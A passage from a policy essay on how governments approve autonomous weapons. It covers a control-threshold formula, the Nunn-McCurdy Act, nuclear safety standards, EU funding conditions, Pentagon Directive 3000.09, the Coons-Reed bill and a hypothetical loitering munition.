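If B = 1 and L = 9, losing control is nine times as bad as the benefit is good. If going without the weapon does no harm (C = 0), the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. If the harm from going without it is 3 (C = 3), the threshold falls to (9 − 3)/10, or 0.6.

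An official who gives the weapon a 75% chance of being controllable would refuse it in the first case and approve it in the second, even though only the estimate of what happens without it has changed. That is why claims about rivals are so powerful in these debates. Anyone who believes that going without the weapon would be as bad as losing control of it (C = 9) has a threshold of zero and would approve it with no evidence of control.

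Officials can also lower the threshold by accident if they count the same benefit twice. Suppose the weapon would save a town. An official might count saving the town as a benefit of having the weapon and losing it as a loss from going without. If the official enters the town's value of 1 under both B and C, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.8. Officials can avoid this by measuring both outcomes of approval against refusal. In the example with C = 3, approving a controllable weapon leaves the country 4 better off than refusing, and approving an uncontrollable one leaves it 6 worse off. The government should therefore want the odds that the weapon is controllable to be better than 6 to 4, which means a probability above 0.6, as before.

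The model's biggest omission is the option of testing for longer. With B = 1, L = 9 and C = 3 as before, and p = 0.7, the formula favours approval, which is worth 0.7 − 2.7 = −2, over refusal, which is worth −3. Another trial that settled the question for certain would let the government approve the weapon if it was controllable and refuse it if not, for an average of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Waiting for that trial is better than immediate approval as long as the loss from delay is less than 1.8. Real trials are never that conclusive, so the true value of waiting is lower, but a weapon that passes the threshold can still be worth testing further.

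The model also treats control as all or nothing. A loitering munition may be controllable over open desert but not in a town, so it would be sensible to approve it only for the desert. The model also leaves out who suffers the losses, though a ministry would probably set L lower than villagers near the target would. Finally, p is a judgment rather than a measurement, and the people best placed to make that judgment usually want the project to continue.

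So the formula does not determine what threshold a government should set. It is useful because officials must write down their assumptions to use it, and a legislator can then see whether the case for approval depends on evidence about the weapon or on fear of an enemy.

### A law that cancels expensive weapons on paper

The United States already has a rule that stops weapons programs by default, though it concerns cost. Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act in 1982 to make the Pentagon report large cost overruns, and in 2009 it added a presumption that programs with the worst overruns would be canceled.

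The law measures the cost per unit against two baselines. Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives the threshold for a "critical" breach as growth of 25% over the current estimate or 50% over the original one. Growth of 15% over the current estimate or 30% over the original is "significant" and has to be reported to Congress, but it doesn't put the programme at risk of termination. Congress amended the termination section in December 2025 but kept the presumption of termination. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold* list only small changes, such as removing a duty to consult the military's requirements council.

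After a critical breach, the defence secretary must end the programme unless he certifies five points to Congress within 60 days of a cost report falling due. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets them out:

1. The programme is essential to national security.
2. No cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability.
3. The Pentagon's director of cost assessment finds the new cost estimates reasonable.
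4. The programme matters more than the programmes that will lose money to pay for it.
5. Its managers can keep costs under control.

The rule is severe as written, but it has ended few programmes. Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016) counted 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015 and linked three of them, or one in eight, to the cancellations of an armed reconnaissance helicopter, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a family of vehicle radios. Only the last two cancellations came after Congress created the presumption. A fourth cancellation, of a naval missile defence programme, dates from 2001. The Project On Government Oversight's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* (2025) counted four terminations out of 37 breaches, but it included the 2001 case although its count of breaches starts in 2007, and 13 of the 37 were significant rather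 than critical.

Cancellations are an incomplete measure of the act's effect, since the threat of cancellation can make managers more careful. Breaches of both kinds fell from about six a year in 2007–2010 to about two a year in 2011–2015, but few analysts credited the act, according to the Congressional Research Service. Other possible explanations included tighter budgets, better estimates and fewer new programmes.

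Certification saved the Sentinel, a nuclear missile that will replace the 1970s-era Minuteman III. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel had breached the critical threshold, with an expected overrun of 37%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review, But Cost Jumps 81%*. By the end of the Pentagon's review in July, the overrun had risen to 81%, for a total cost of $140.9 billion, but the Pentagon still certified the programme.

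William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, certified all five points. According to the Department of Defense's announcement, he had also led the review and was the official who decided whether Sentinel could move to the next stage of development. He may well have been right, because the United States had no replacement ready for its ageing missiles. But he was judging a programme he was already responsible for, and almost any nuclear missile could meet the requirement of being "essential to national security".

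Certification did have consequences. LaPlante withdrew Sentinel's approval for full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme. In February 2026 the first flight was due in March 2028, about four years late, and the programme still had no final software design, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026). Defense Daily reported that the restructuring was still under way when Congress's auditors published their annual weapons review later that year.

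A law on control that copied Nunn-McCurdy would have several faults, the first being what officials must certify. None of Nunn-McCurdy's five points requires a good excuse for the overrun, and an equivalent law for autonomous weapons could let a secretary certify that a drone was essential without showing that anyone could control it. If a government wants an exception for emergencies, it would be more honest to require an official to state that control has not been shown and that the project is going ahead because of a war.

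The act also applies only to the largest programmes, those expected to exceed about $3 billion for procurement or $525 million for research, in 2020 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many loitering munitions cost far less, so a law on control would need to depend on what a weapon can do, not its price. Managers also find ways around thresholds. The Marine Corps reportedly cut a planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach. A developer facing a rule on autonomous weapons might similarly describe a drone as semi-autonomous when only the crew's instructions make it so.

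The act's checks also come late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in 2011 that nearly 40% of breaches came after the decision to start production, when fewer options remain. The Congressional Research Service calculated that as many as 255 days could pass between a manager's first suspicion of a critical breach and the secretary's certification. An autonomous weapon could go through several software updates in that time.

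The Project On Government Oversight, which campaigns against waste in government, calls certification a "box-checking exercise" and wants to require Congress's approval for any programme to continue after a critical breach. A programme would then end if Congress did nothing, whereas now it survives as long as the secretary signs the certification.

The law's coverage of highly classified programmes is worth copying. In December 2024 Congress extended the cost reports and the termination procedure to such programmes, which had been exempt, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions*. The reports go to the congressional defence committees. A stop-by-default rule can therefore cover secret programmes, though secrecy keeps the public from seeing how officials apply it.

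### A numerical standard for nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapons must meet a much more exact standard of control. In 1968 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, set limits on the chance that a warhead would detonate before anyone had armed it. The chance must be below one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, and below one in a million for each accident, such as a fire or a plane crash. If an explosion starts at a single point in the warhead's conventional explosive, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must also not exceed one in a million.

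Engineers cannot check this by crashing a million aircraft, so they argue from the weapon's design. They enclose the parts that fire the warhead in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity, and they put two switches, called strong links, in the only path through it. Each switch closes only when it receives a particular signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. If each has less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is less than one in a million.

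Much of the argument depends on the words "and the failures are independent", because one fire could destroy both switches. So the engineers add a weak link, a component the weapon needs in order to detonate. They design it to fail in the heat before the strong links do, which leaves the weapon unable to detonate when the strong links fail.

This precedent shows that proof of control is not too much to ask of weapons engineers, who have worked to a numerical standard for more than half a century on weapons their governments considered vital. The standard was possible because an accidental nuclear detonation is unmistakable and a physical barrier can block the path to it. No such barrier can rule out a drone attacking the wrong vehicle, because that error depends on weather, camouflage, the enemy's tricks and what else is on the road.

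Some parts of an autonomous weapon are more like a warhead, because engineers could set a maximum failure rate for them without solving the problem of recognising tanks. One example is a separate lock that could prevent a munition from arming outside its permitted area or after its permitted hour. A regulator might therefore require a maximum failure rate for the limits on area and time, and a different kind of evidence for how the weapon chooses targets.

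Even this standard was less firm for older warheads. Some designed before 1968 did not meet the new limits, and the armed forces kept a number of them for years while safety engineers pressed for changes. A rule on autonomous weapons would also need to specify how to treat systems already in service, including air defence guns that have worked for decades without a formal demonstration of control.

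### Europe's condition on funding

The European Union applies a version of the rule to its defence funding. Regulation 2021/697 created the European Defence Fund, which has about €8 billion for joint research and development from 2021 to 2027. Article 10(6) bars the fund from supporting lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans.

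This rule is closer to the demand for control than Nunn-McCurdy is, because its condition is control itself and a project that fails it gets nothing from the fund. Applicants complete an ethics self-assessment, and the European Commission screens proposals before it awards grants, so control is considered before most of the money is spent.

The article's wording also narrows it. "Possibility" means only that the design must allow a person to control the weapon, even if soldiers later choose not to. Because the condition covers "strikes against humans", someone could argue that it excludes a munition built to destroy tanks, although tanks usually have people inside. As an exception, the fund may still support early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes. This exception is consistent with the case for treating missile interceptors differently, but many weapons can be described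 as countermeasures.

The condition also applies only to money from the fund. A member state can pay for the same weapon from its national budget, which is the bigger source of money for most large projects. Losing a grant is therefore only a minor penalty for a determined government, although it does hurt the company.

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the supplier is public or private (Article 2(3)). A system built for the army comes under the act if a police force starts using it. The act requires makers of "high-risk" civilian systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to design them for effective human oversight and to assess whether they comply before selling them.

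The lawmakers' stated reasons were that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that public international law is the more suitable framework for AI used in lethal force. The first reason is correct under the EU's treaties, but the second would be more convincing if states had agreed on international rules for autonomous weapons. As things stand, a company selling recruitment software in Europe will have a clearer legal duty to show human oversight than one selling loitering munitions.

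### When the person who refuses must explain

The Pentagon has recently reversed the burden of proof for equipment that detects, jams or shoots down drones. On 28 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a memo to speed up its use. Any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which runs the Pentagon's counter-drone work, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors. If an approving office has not answered within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's front office.

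Other provisions of the memo are also meant to speed up approval. Approvers will issue interim or conditional approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, and the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of getting the information they need. The memo also requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

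A corrected version issued on 5 November mainly removed references to a deputy general counsel who would have helped coordinate reviews before fielding. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force.

A request left unanswered for 30 days goes up to the secretary's office but is not automatically approved. The Pentagon's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the memo does not change the rules on operational use or authorise compromises to safety. But agreeing is easier than refusing, because an official who refuses now has to sign a document and send it to people whose job is to get the equipment into use.

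There is a decent case for the policy. Unidentified drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and the Pentagon's inspector general found that a large share of installations lacked approval to use counter-drone systems, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Much of this equipment targets small, unmanned machines. In the formula, L is fairly low and C is high. With B = 1, L = 2 and C = 1.5, the threshold is 0.5/3, or about 17%. It therefore makes sense to ask the person refusing for reasons.

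Those numbers would be wrong for a weapon that finds and attacks vehicles near a village, or for a jammer that could disrupt aircraft over a busy airport. With L = 9, and the same benefit and the same harm from going without the system, the threshold is 75%. A default that suits equipment for defending a remote base could therefore do a lot of harm if officials extended it to attack weapons because it had sped up approvals.

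## The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons and the bills to make it law

On paper, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 still forbids the military to develop or field most autonomous weapons that attack until three senior officials have approved them, and each weapon needs approval twice. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's official text, includes a flow chart that ends a failed review with "Do not develop or field the system." But all the officials work for the Pentagon, which can waive the rule or rewrite it. President Trump ordered a rewrite on 5 June 2026. Five days later, a Senate committee finished a bill that would put much of the existing directive into law.

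### Which weapons need senior review

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through testing and a legal review. Four groups can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided that nobody intends them to work autonomously in any mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by shooting at objects in a sudden or massed attack;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again by shooting at objects;
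- weapons that use only non-lethal and non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

The Phalanx guns on ships belong to the second group. A loitering munition that searches for and attacks any tank of a particular model fits none of the groups, so it needs senior review.

The armed service that wants a weapon makes the first decision about whether it belongs in one of these groups. The service must document its reasons, and a Pentagon working group will give advice if asked, but nobody has to publish the reasons or the advice. This leaves some room for argument about drones that could attack by themselves but that a service plans to use more cautiously. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which might count as autonomous by some measures, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision. A service that planned to use the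 drone only in this way could argue that it was semi-autonomous. A commander who later wanted to let the drone choose its own targets would need senior approval first.

Commanders may not notice when they cross that line. Tan imagines a swarm of drones launched at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the drones search for them one by one. The attack began as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the formation. The directive does not settle whether the attack is still semi-autonomous after the formation has broken up.

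### The two reviews

The first review comes before formal development, which for most weapons starts after engineers have finished a preliminary design and reduced the main technical risks. The officials must verify seven points:

1. The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment.
2. The weapon will finish its attack within the time and area they intend, or else break off or get new instructions.
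3. Its design and planned use take account of the risk to people and things that are not targets.
4. Its safety features, tamper protection and cybersecurity make failures less likely and less harmful.
5. There are plans to test it under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures.
6. If it uses AI, there are plans to follow the department's AI principles.
7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

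The second review comes before fielding and requires more than plans. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions off. The department must have a way to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail, and lawyers must have completed a full review.

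The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the armed forces, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Any one of them can stop a weapon by refusing to approve it.

The directive contains no figure for how reliable a weapon must be. Testing has to meet a "sufficient standard" given the harm that a mistaken attack could do, and under the glossary's definition, officials should reduce failures to acceptable levels, not to the lowest possible level. That is sensible, since any weapon that fires could hit the wrong target. However, it leaves the three officials to choose the acceptable rate of mistaken attacks, a choice that Simpson and Müller would give to a public authority. The research under secretary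 is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and the Pentagon could supply the missing figure by publishing them.

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the approval no longer covers it. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review, but testing and the ordinary legal review still apply. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require anyone to tell Congress.

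It is hard to tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or any that did had received a waiver. The Pentagon stayed quiet about reviews after it updated the directive (DefenseScoop, 2023), and three years later it still disclosed little about which weapons it had reviewed (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Even if the review has never refused a weapon, it might be working well, because the services may drop bad projects before they reach it. It might also be a formality, and the public record does not show which.

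### What the directive leaves free

Michael Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023. In 2025, he wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems* for War on the Rocks to correct three myths about the directive.

The Pentagon's policy does not ban any autonomous weapons, though some people think it does. The legal review would reject a weapon that nobody could use lawfully, whether or not it was autonomous. Horowitz describes the senior review as a simple checklist drawn from existing rules, but he thinks some weapons would be harder to get through it than others. It is easier to show that software can recognise enemy ships than that it can judge whether a particular person is a combatant.

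Contrary to another myth, the directive does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz says the phrase was left out intentionally. He imagines a missile that uses AI to find enemy aircraft where radio links do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile. After launch, it looks for a target by itself and nobody can overrule it. He argues that this satisfies the requirement for human judgment, because accountable people decided to use force and to use this weapon.

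Pentagon officials have helped this myth persist. NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026) that an official, asked about the planned rewrite, replied that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has "always been in the loop". Horowitz's missile could pass the review even though it would not fit that description. A legislator who relied on the official's answer might mistakenly believe that human approval was already required and see no need to write the requirement into law.

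The directive does not regulate research, experiments or prototypes, according to Horowitz, who lists the belief that it does as his third myth. The three senior officials need not approve a weapon until it is about to enter formal development, so a team may already have built and flown a prototype before they review it. But the military cannot send an unapproved prototype into combat by calling it an experiment, because the directive's definition of fielding includes prototypes in operational use.

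Horowitz worries mainly that these myths hold the military back, since officers who wrongly believe a weapon is forbidden will not ask for it. Critics of autonomous weapons can use the same facts to argue that the directive is weaker than people think. Both can be right, because confusion about a rule can discourage some useful projects even if the rule itself fails to stop a dangerous one.

### The overdue rewrite

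The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the new version every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. It may be late or may have issued one privately, but the 2023 version remains the best public guide to the policy.

The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. If the Pentagon applied this definition strictly to a single weapon in flight, the requirement would be more demanding than the existing directive, because nobody can correct Horowitz's missile after launch. The Pentagon could avoid this result by interpreting control as control over a whole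 fleet, which it could ground after an accident.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the short deadline. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent American weapons or faulty targeting recommendations from causing attacks on American troops. He pointed out that an ally might restrict American bases or flights after an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident. He wanted answers by 26 June. A week after the letter, NOTUS reported that he had not heard back.

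The military's targeting doctrine, revised without announcement in April 2026, suggests where Pentagon policy may be heading. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine envisions moving from systems in which humans initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor it. The doctrine also raises the possibility that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and does not replace the directive, but it shows that the reasons for rewriting the directive could go beyond clarifying definitions.

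### The Coons-Reed bill

On 8 June 2026 Chris Coons and Jack Reed, senior Democrats on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee and its Armed Services Committee, introduced a bill that would write a version of the review into law, so the Pentagon could not change it by itself. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (S. 4707) copies much of the directive word for word, but it changes who decides and when.

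| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who decides | Three officials, each of whom must approve | The under secretary for research and engineering |
| Second review | Before fielding | Before fielding |
| Who decides | Three officials, each of whom must approve | The same under secretary, after consulting the vice chairman |
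| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
| What officials can waive | The whole senior review | The updated legal review |
| Who can change the rule | The Pentagon | Congress |

Holding the first review earlier significantly tightens the rules, because it covers prototypes that the directive exempts. It could also slow down cheap experiments that help engineers find out whether a weapon can be controlled.

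Giving the decision to one official would loosen the review. That official, the under secretary for research, is responsible for promoting new technology, and the bill would not require approval from the policy and acquisition chiefs, who can now refuse it. The directive's three approvals would still apply alongside the law, but only as long as the Pentagon kept them.

Before prototyping, the under secretary would have to verify all but one of the directive's seven points, the exception being the one about AI principles. Before fielding, the under secretary would have to verify four: that commanders and operators have shown they can exercise appropriate judgment, that safety and security features are in place, that lawyers have updated their review, and that someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures. The bill would move the other requirements, including test results and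 training, to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions.

Under the directive, that office evaluates only the autonomous weapons on its own oversight list. The bill would make it responsible for every system the law covers, however the Pentagon bought it. The director would have to "ensure" that each system works against an enemy who adapts, that operators can activate and deactivate its functions, and that software changes do not weaken its safety features. But no clause expressly requires the director's agreement before a system is fielded. A director could argue that the duty to ensure these things implies a power to refuse, but an under secretary could dispute that reading.

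The bill sorts weapons into Level 1, which pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2, which pose moderate or high risk. In their summary of the bill, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) describe this as scaling human oversight to risk, but the bill does not set different duties for the two levels. It also presents the levels as definitions of "appropriate levels of human judgment", although they describe how dangerous a weapon is, not what a person must do. This weakens the bill's prohibition on autonomous weapons using lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment. Its other two prohibitions are clearer: AI may not decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and the Pentagon may not use it to monitor or target people in the United States without a warrant, except as other law allows.

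The legal waiver also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It allows the under secretary to temporarily waive an updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a conflict or for a compelling national interest. The sponsors presumably meant "no longer than one year", but as written the clause allows an open-ended delay.

The three-year limit is an improvement because it would force officials to review weapons again even if nobody admitted that the weapons had changed. Weapons that the Pentagon had already approved or exempted under the directive would also need a new review, although the bill sets no date for this. The bill's weak point is that it counts a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon as approved, but omits the directive's list of changes that require a new review. A developer could describe new targeting software as a small change.

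### Ten exceptions

The first nine exceptions come mostly from the directive. One covers supervised defensive weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, and another covers those that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. The other seven cover unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, systems that are not weapons, and cyber tools that officials reasonably judge to be non-lethal.

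The bill copies the directive's exemptions but makes some of them wider. Under the directive, a Phalanx gun is exempt from the senior review but must still meet the rules on design and testing. Under the bill, an excepted weapon is exempt from the review, the duty of human monitoring and the new testing duties. The bill also drops the words that limit the directive's exemption for interceptors to local defence, so a supervised weapon that shot down missiles over a wide area might be exempt under the bill but not under the directive.

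The bill requires review of "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which suggests that it covers decision-support systems that recommend targets. But this software is not a weapon, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the bill's exception for systems that are not weapons excludes it. Congress would need to clarify this if it wants the law to apply to the AI that the military already uses most.

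The tenth exception covers weapons that no human operator continuously monitors. The bill would otherwise require personnel to monitor deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons consistently and to keep a means of disengaging or deactivating them. Horowitz's missile would probably fail that requirement, as would a loitering munition whose radio link the enemy had jammed. To exempt such a weapon, the defence secretary would first have to complete the review and find that it was safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved weapons under continuous supervision. He would then notify the congressional defence committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of each house), and the exemption would take effect if none of the four objected within 30 days.

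This part of the bill comes closest to requiring proof of control as a condition of giving up supervision. The comparison is sensible, because a distracted operator can be worse than no operator. The provision also gives elected representatives a direct say over a particular weapon, which the directive never does, but that say is probably unconstitutional.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement. Congress had let the attorney general suspend a person's deportation unless either house passed a resolution against it, and the House of Representatives used this power to override the suspension of Jagdish Chadha's deportation. The Court held that the House was in effect making law. The Constitution requires both houses to pass a law and present it to the president, who can veto it. A committee is only part of one house, so its objection almost certainly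 could not bind the defence secretary.

The Court rejected Congress's veto over the attorney general's power to suspend deportations, even though Congress had attached the veto when it granted the power. That precedent weighs against a reply the sponsors might make, that a committee's objection only prevents an exception and takes nothing away from the secretary.

If the courts struck down the veto, Congress could be worse off than if the bill had no tenth exception. In Chadha's case, the Court struck down the veto but kept the attorney general's power. If judges treated the bill the same way, the secretary could exempt an unsupervised weapon without the consent of anyone in Congress. Judges would ask whether Congress would have created the exception without the veto, so the sponsors could guard against this outcome by adding that the exception is void if the veto is struck down.

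There are lawful ways to give Congress a say. The bill could make the secretary notify Congress and wait 30 days, during which Congress could pass a law against the exemption. But the president could veto that law, so opponents would usually need a two-thirds vote in both houses. A stronger version would allow the exemption only if Congress passed a law approving it. If Congress did nothing, the requirement for human monitoring would stay in place.

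Even an unenforceable objection may have some effect. Congress has kept writing such clauses since 1983, and agencies have often respected them because the same committees handle their budgets. But a safeguard for weapons that no human supervises should not depend on whether the secretary wants to stay on good terms with a committee.

### What the Senate committee kept and added

The Senate Armed Services Committee included a modified version of the Coons-Reed bill in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law. The Republican majority accepted it as part of the base text, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also contains substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, both Democrats.

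The committee kept the review process, the role of the test office, the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the aim of maximising the military's use of AI. It did more than Coons and Reed to explain what that phrase requires. Under its draft, operators must be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end an attack, and the weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. The weapon must also provide enough monitoring data and keep records of how it selected its targets. NOTUS still found that the draft did not spell out what human judgment would look like. That criticism is fair, because a person can have all these tools and barely use them.

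The record-keeping rule may be the most valuable of these additions, because investigators can reconstruct a wrongful attack only from what the weapon recorded.

The committee also added a repository of incidents, which would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because serious accidents may be too rare to reveal a pattern. If 20 drones lock on to farm vehicles and operators stop every one, nobody is hurt, but engineers can learn from the reports that the drone mistakes farm vehicles for targets. The repository would depend on honest reports from units that may fear blame or the loss of a weapon they like. The draft would also make the Pentagon report incidents and share details of AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS.

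On nuclear weapons, the committee extended the ban to cover decisions to detonate as well as decisions to launch. It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban the use of AI in choosing nuclear targets, or the more specific protections against domestic surveillance that other Democratic senators had proposed.

Another proposal, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, focuses more on targeting software. For five years, it would require the military to check targets generated by AI against sources that do not use AI. Such a check might be especially appealing after American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran, reportedly because outdated data labelled it as a military site. But it would catch such a mistake only if the second source was more up to date, and sources that do not use AI can be outdated too.

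Section 917 might undermine the rest of the Senate committee's draft. It would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would therefore be testing weapons that it wanted to use. Congress could prevent this from weakening the review by stating that the command's tests do not replace those of the independent test office.

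Section 917 appeared only in the Senate's version of the NDAA, and it was unclear in early October whether it would stay in the bill after negotiations with the House. Congress had still not finished the bill in early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has gone ahead with its own plans for a command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new guidance on 2 December.

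### One drone from sketch to battlefield

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition called Lapwing to hunt one model of enemy tank. The army expects jamming, so Lapwing has to keep working after it loses its radio link. Suppose also that Congress has passed the Coons-Reed bill as written.

The army first has to classify Lapwing. If it promises that crews will pick out a particular tank formation before every launch, it can call the drone semi-autonomous, and the bill's review of autonomous weapons will not apply. The army could do this before anyone outside it has examined the drone. But it wants Lapwing to find tanks that nobody has spotted, so it admits that the drone is autonomous and places it in Level 2.

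Before the engineers build a prototype, the research under secretary examines Lapwing's design. The drone has a timer and a lock that prevents the warhead from arming outside the permitted area, but the test plan uses only clean, undamaged tanks in an open field. The under secretary can stop Lapwing here and insist on a plan with decoys, wrecks and civilian vehicles. If he is eager to get the drone into service, he can instead accept the existing plan and leave the problem to the testers.

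The test office adds the missing trials. Lapwing finds most of the tanks, but it also attacks two wrecks and a tractor with a long metal boom. The director concludes that Lapwing does not work as intended. This finding should stop the project, and probably would if it became widely known in the Pentagon. But the under secretary formally decides whether to field the weapon, and test results are not among the four points he must verify. He could decide that better training will solve the problem.

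At the second review, the main difficulty is the radio link, because nobody can monitor or deactivate Lapwing while the enemy is jamming it. The under secretary can refuse to approve Lapwing, or the army can make the drone break off its attack when it loses contact, which would make it useless for its intended job. So the army asks the defence secretary for the tenth exception.

The secretary has to determine that Lapwing is safer and more reliable than an approved alternative with continuous supervision. The army compares it with an older drone, whose tired operators hit the wrong vehicle more often in the same trials. He accepts the comparison and notifies the four committees. One of them objects on the 20th day because of the tractor. Under the bill's text, that objection stops Lapwing. The secretary's lawyers then remind him of the *Chadha* decision, and he has to choose between fielding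 a drone he wants and keeping good relations with the committee.

If he goes ahead, Lapwing also leaves the ordinary review system. Its approval will not expire after three years, because the exception removes that rule, and the test office's duties under the bill will no longer apply to it. A weapon that nobody supervises would therefore face fewer checks after fielding than one with an operator watching it. Congress could fix this by having the exception lift only the monitoring requirement.

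### A department that reviews itself

Several officials could stop Lapwing, but all those before the last stage work for the department that wants it. Self-review has some advantages. Pentagon engineers and lawyers understand the weapons and can see secret data, and a commander does not want a drone that might attack his own troops. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the directive's rewrite because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability.

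That trust is more reasonable where a malfunction would hurt American soldiers than where it would hurt villagers near a target. Internal reviewers also need time and staff. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials in charge of ten military AI projects, which the Government Accountability Office published on 14 October. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

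These projects include software as well as weapons, and some are at an early stage, so the survey does not show that the senior review has failed. But the directive requires reviewers to verify AI principles and monitoring, among other things. If project teams have not planned for them, reviewers will have to delay projects or accept promises.

The test office offers the best protection against an over-eager sponsor, because its job is to find out whether a weapon works, not to buy it. Yet the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Hegseth had already ordered the office in 2025 to shrink to 46 people. The Senate committee would meanwhile give it responsibility for autonomous weapons across the whole department. With so few people, the director would have to rely heavily on data from the services and companies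 that want their weapons approved. If the office lacks the staff to run the tests a law assigns it, people may trust that law more than they should.

Defenders of the bill say a clear review would speed up adoption. Coons and Reed say human oversight is the foundation for using military AI with confidence, and they want the United States to match Chinese and Russian investment. Horowitz's experience gives their argument some support, because officers who know exactly what they must prove are less likely to abandon a useful weapon for fear that it is banned. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy might be outdated within six months. That is a good reason to leave technical test methods to the Pentagon, but it does not apply to who must approve a weapon or whether someone independent has tested it.

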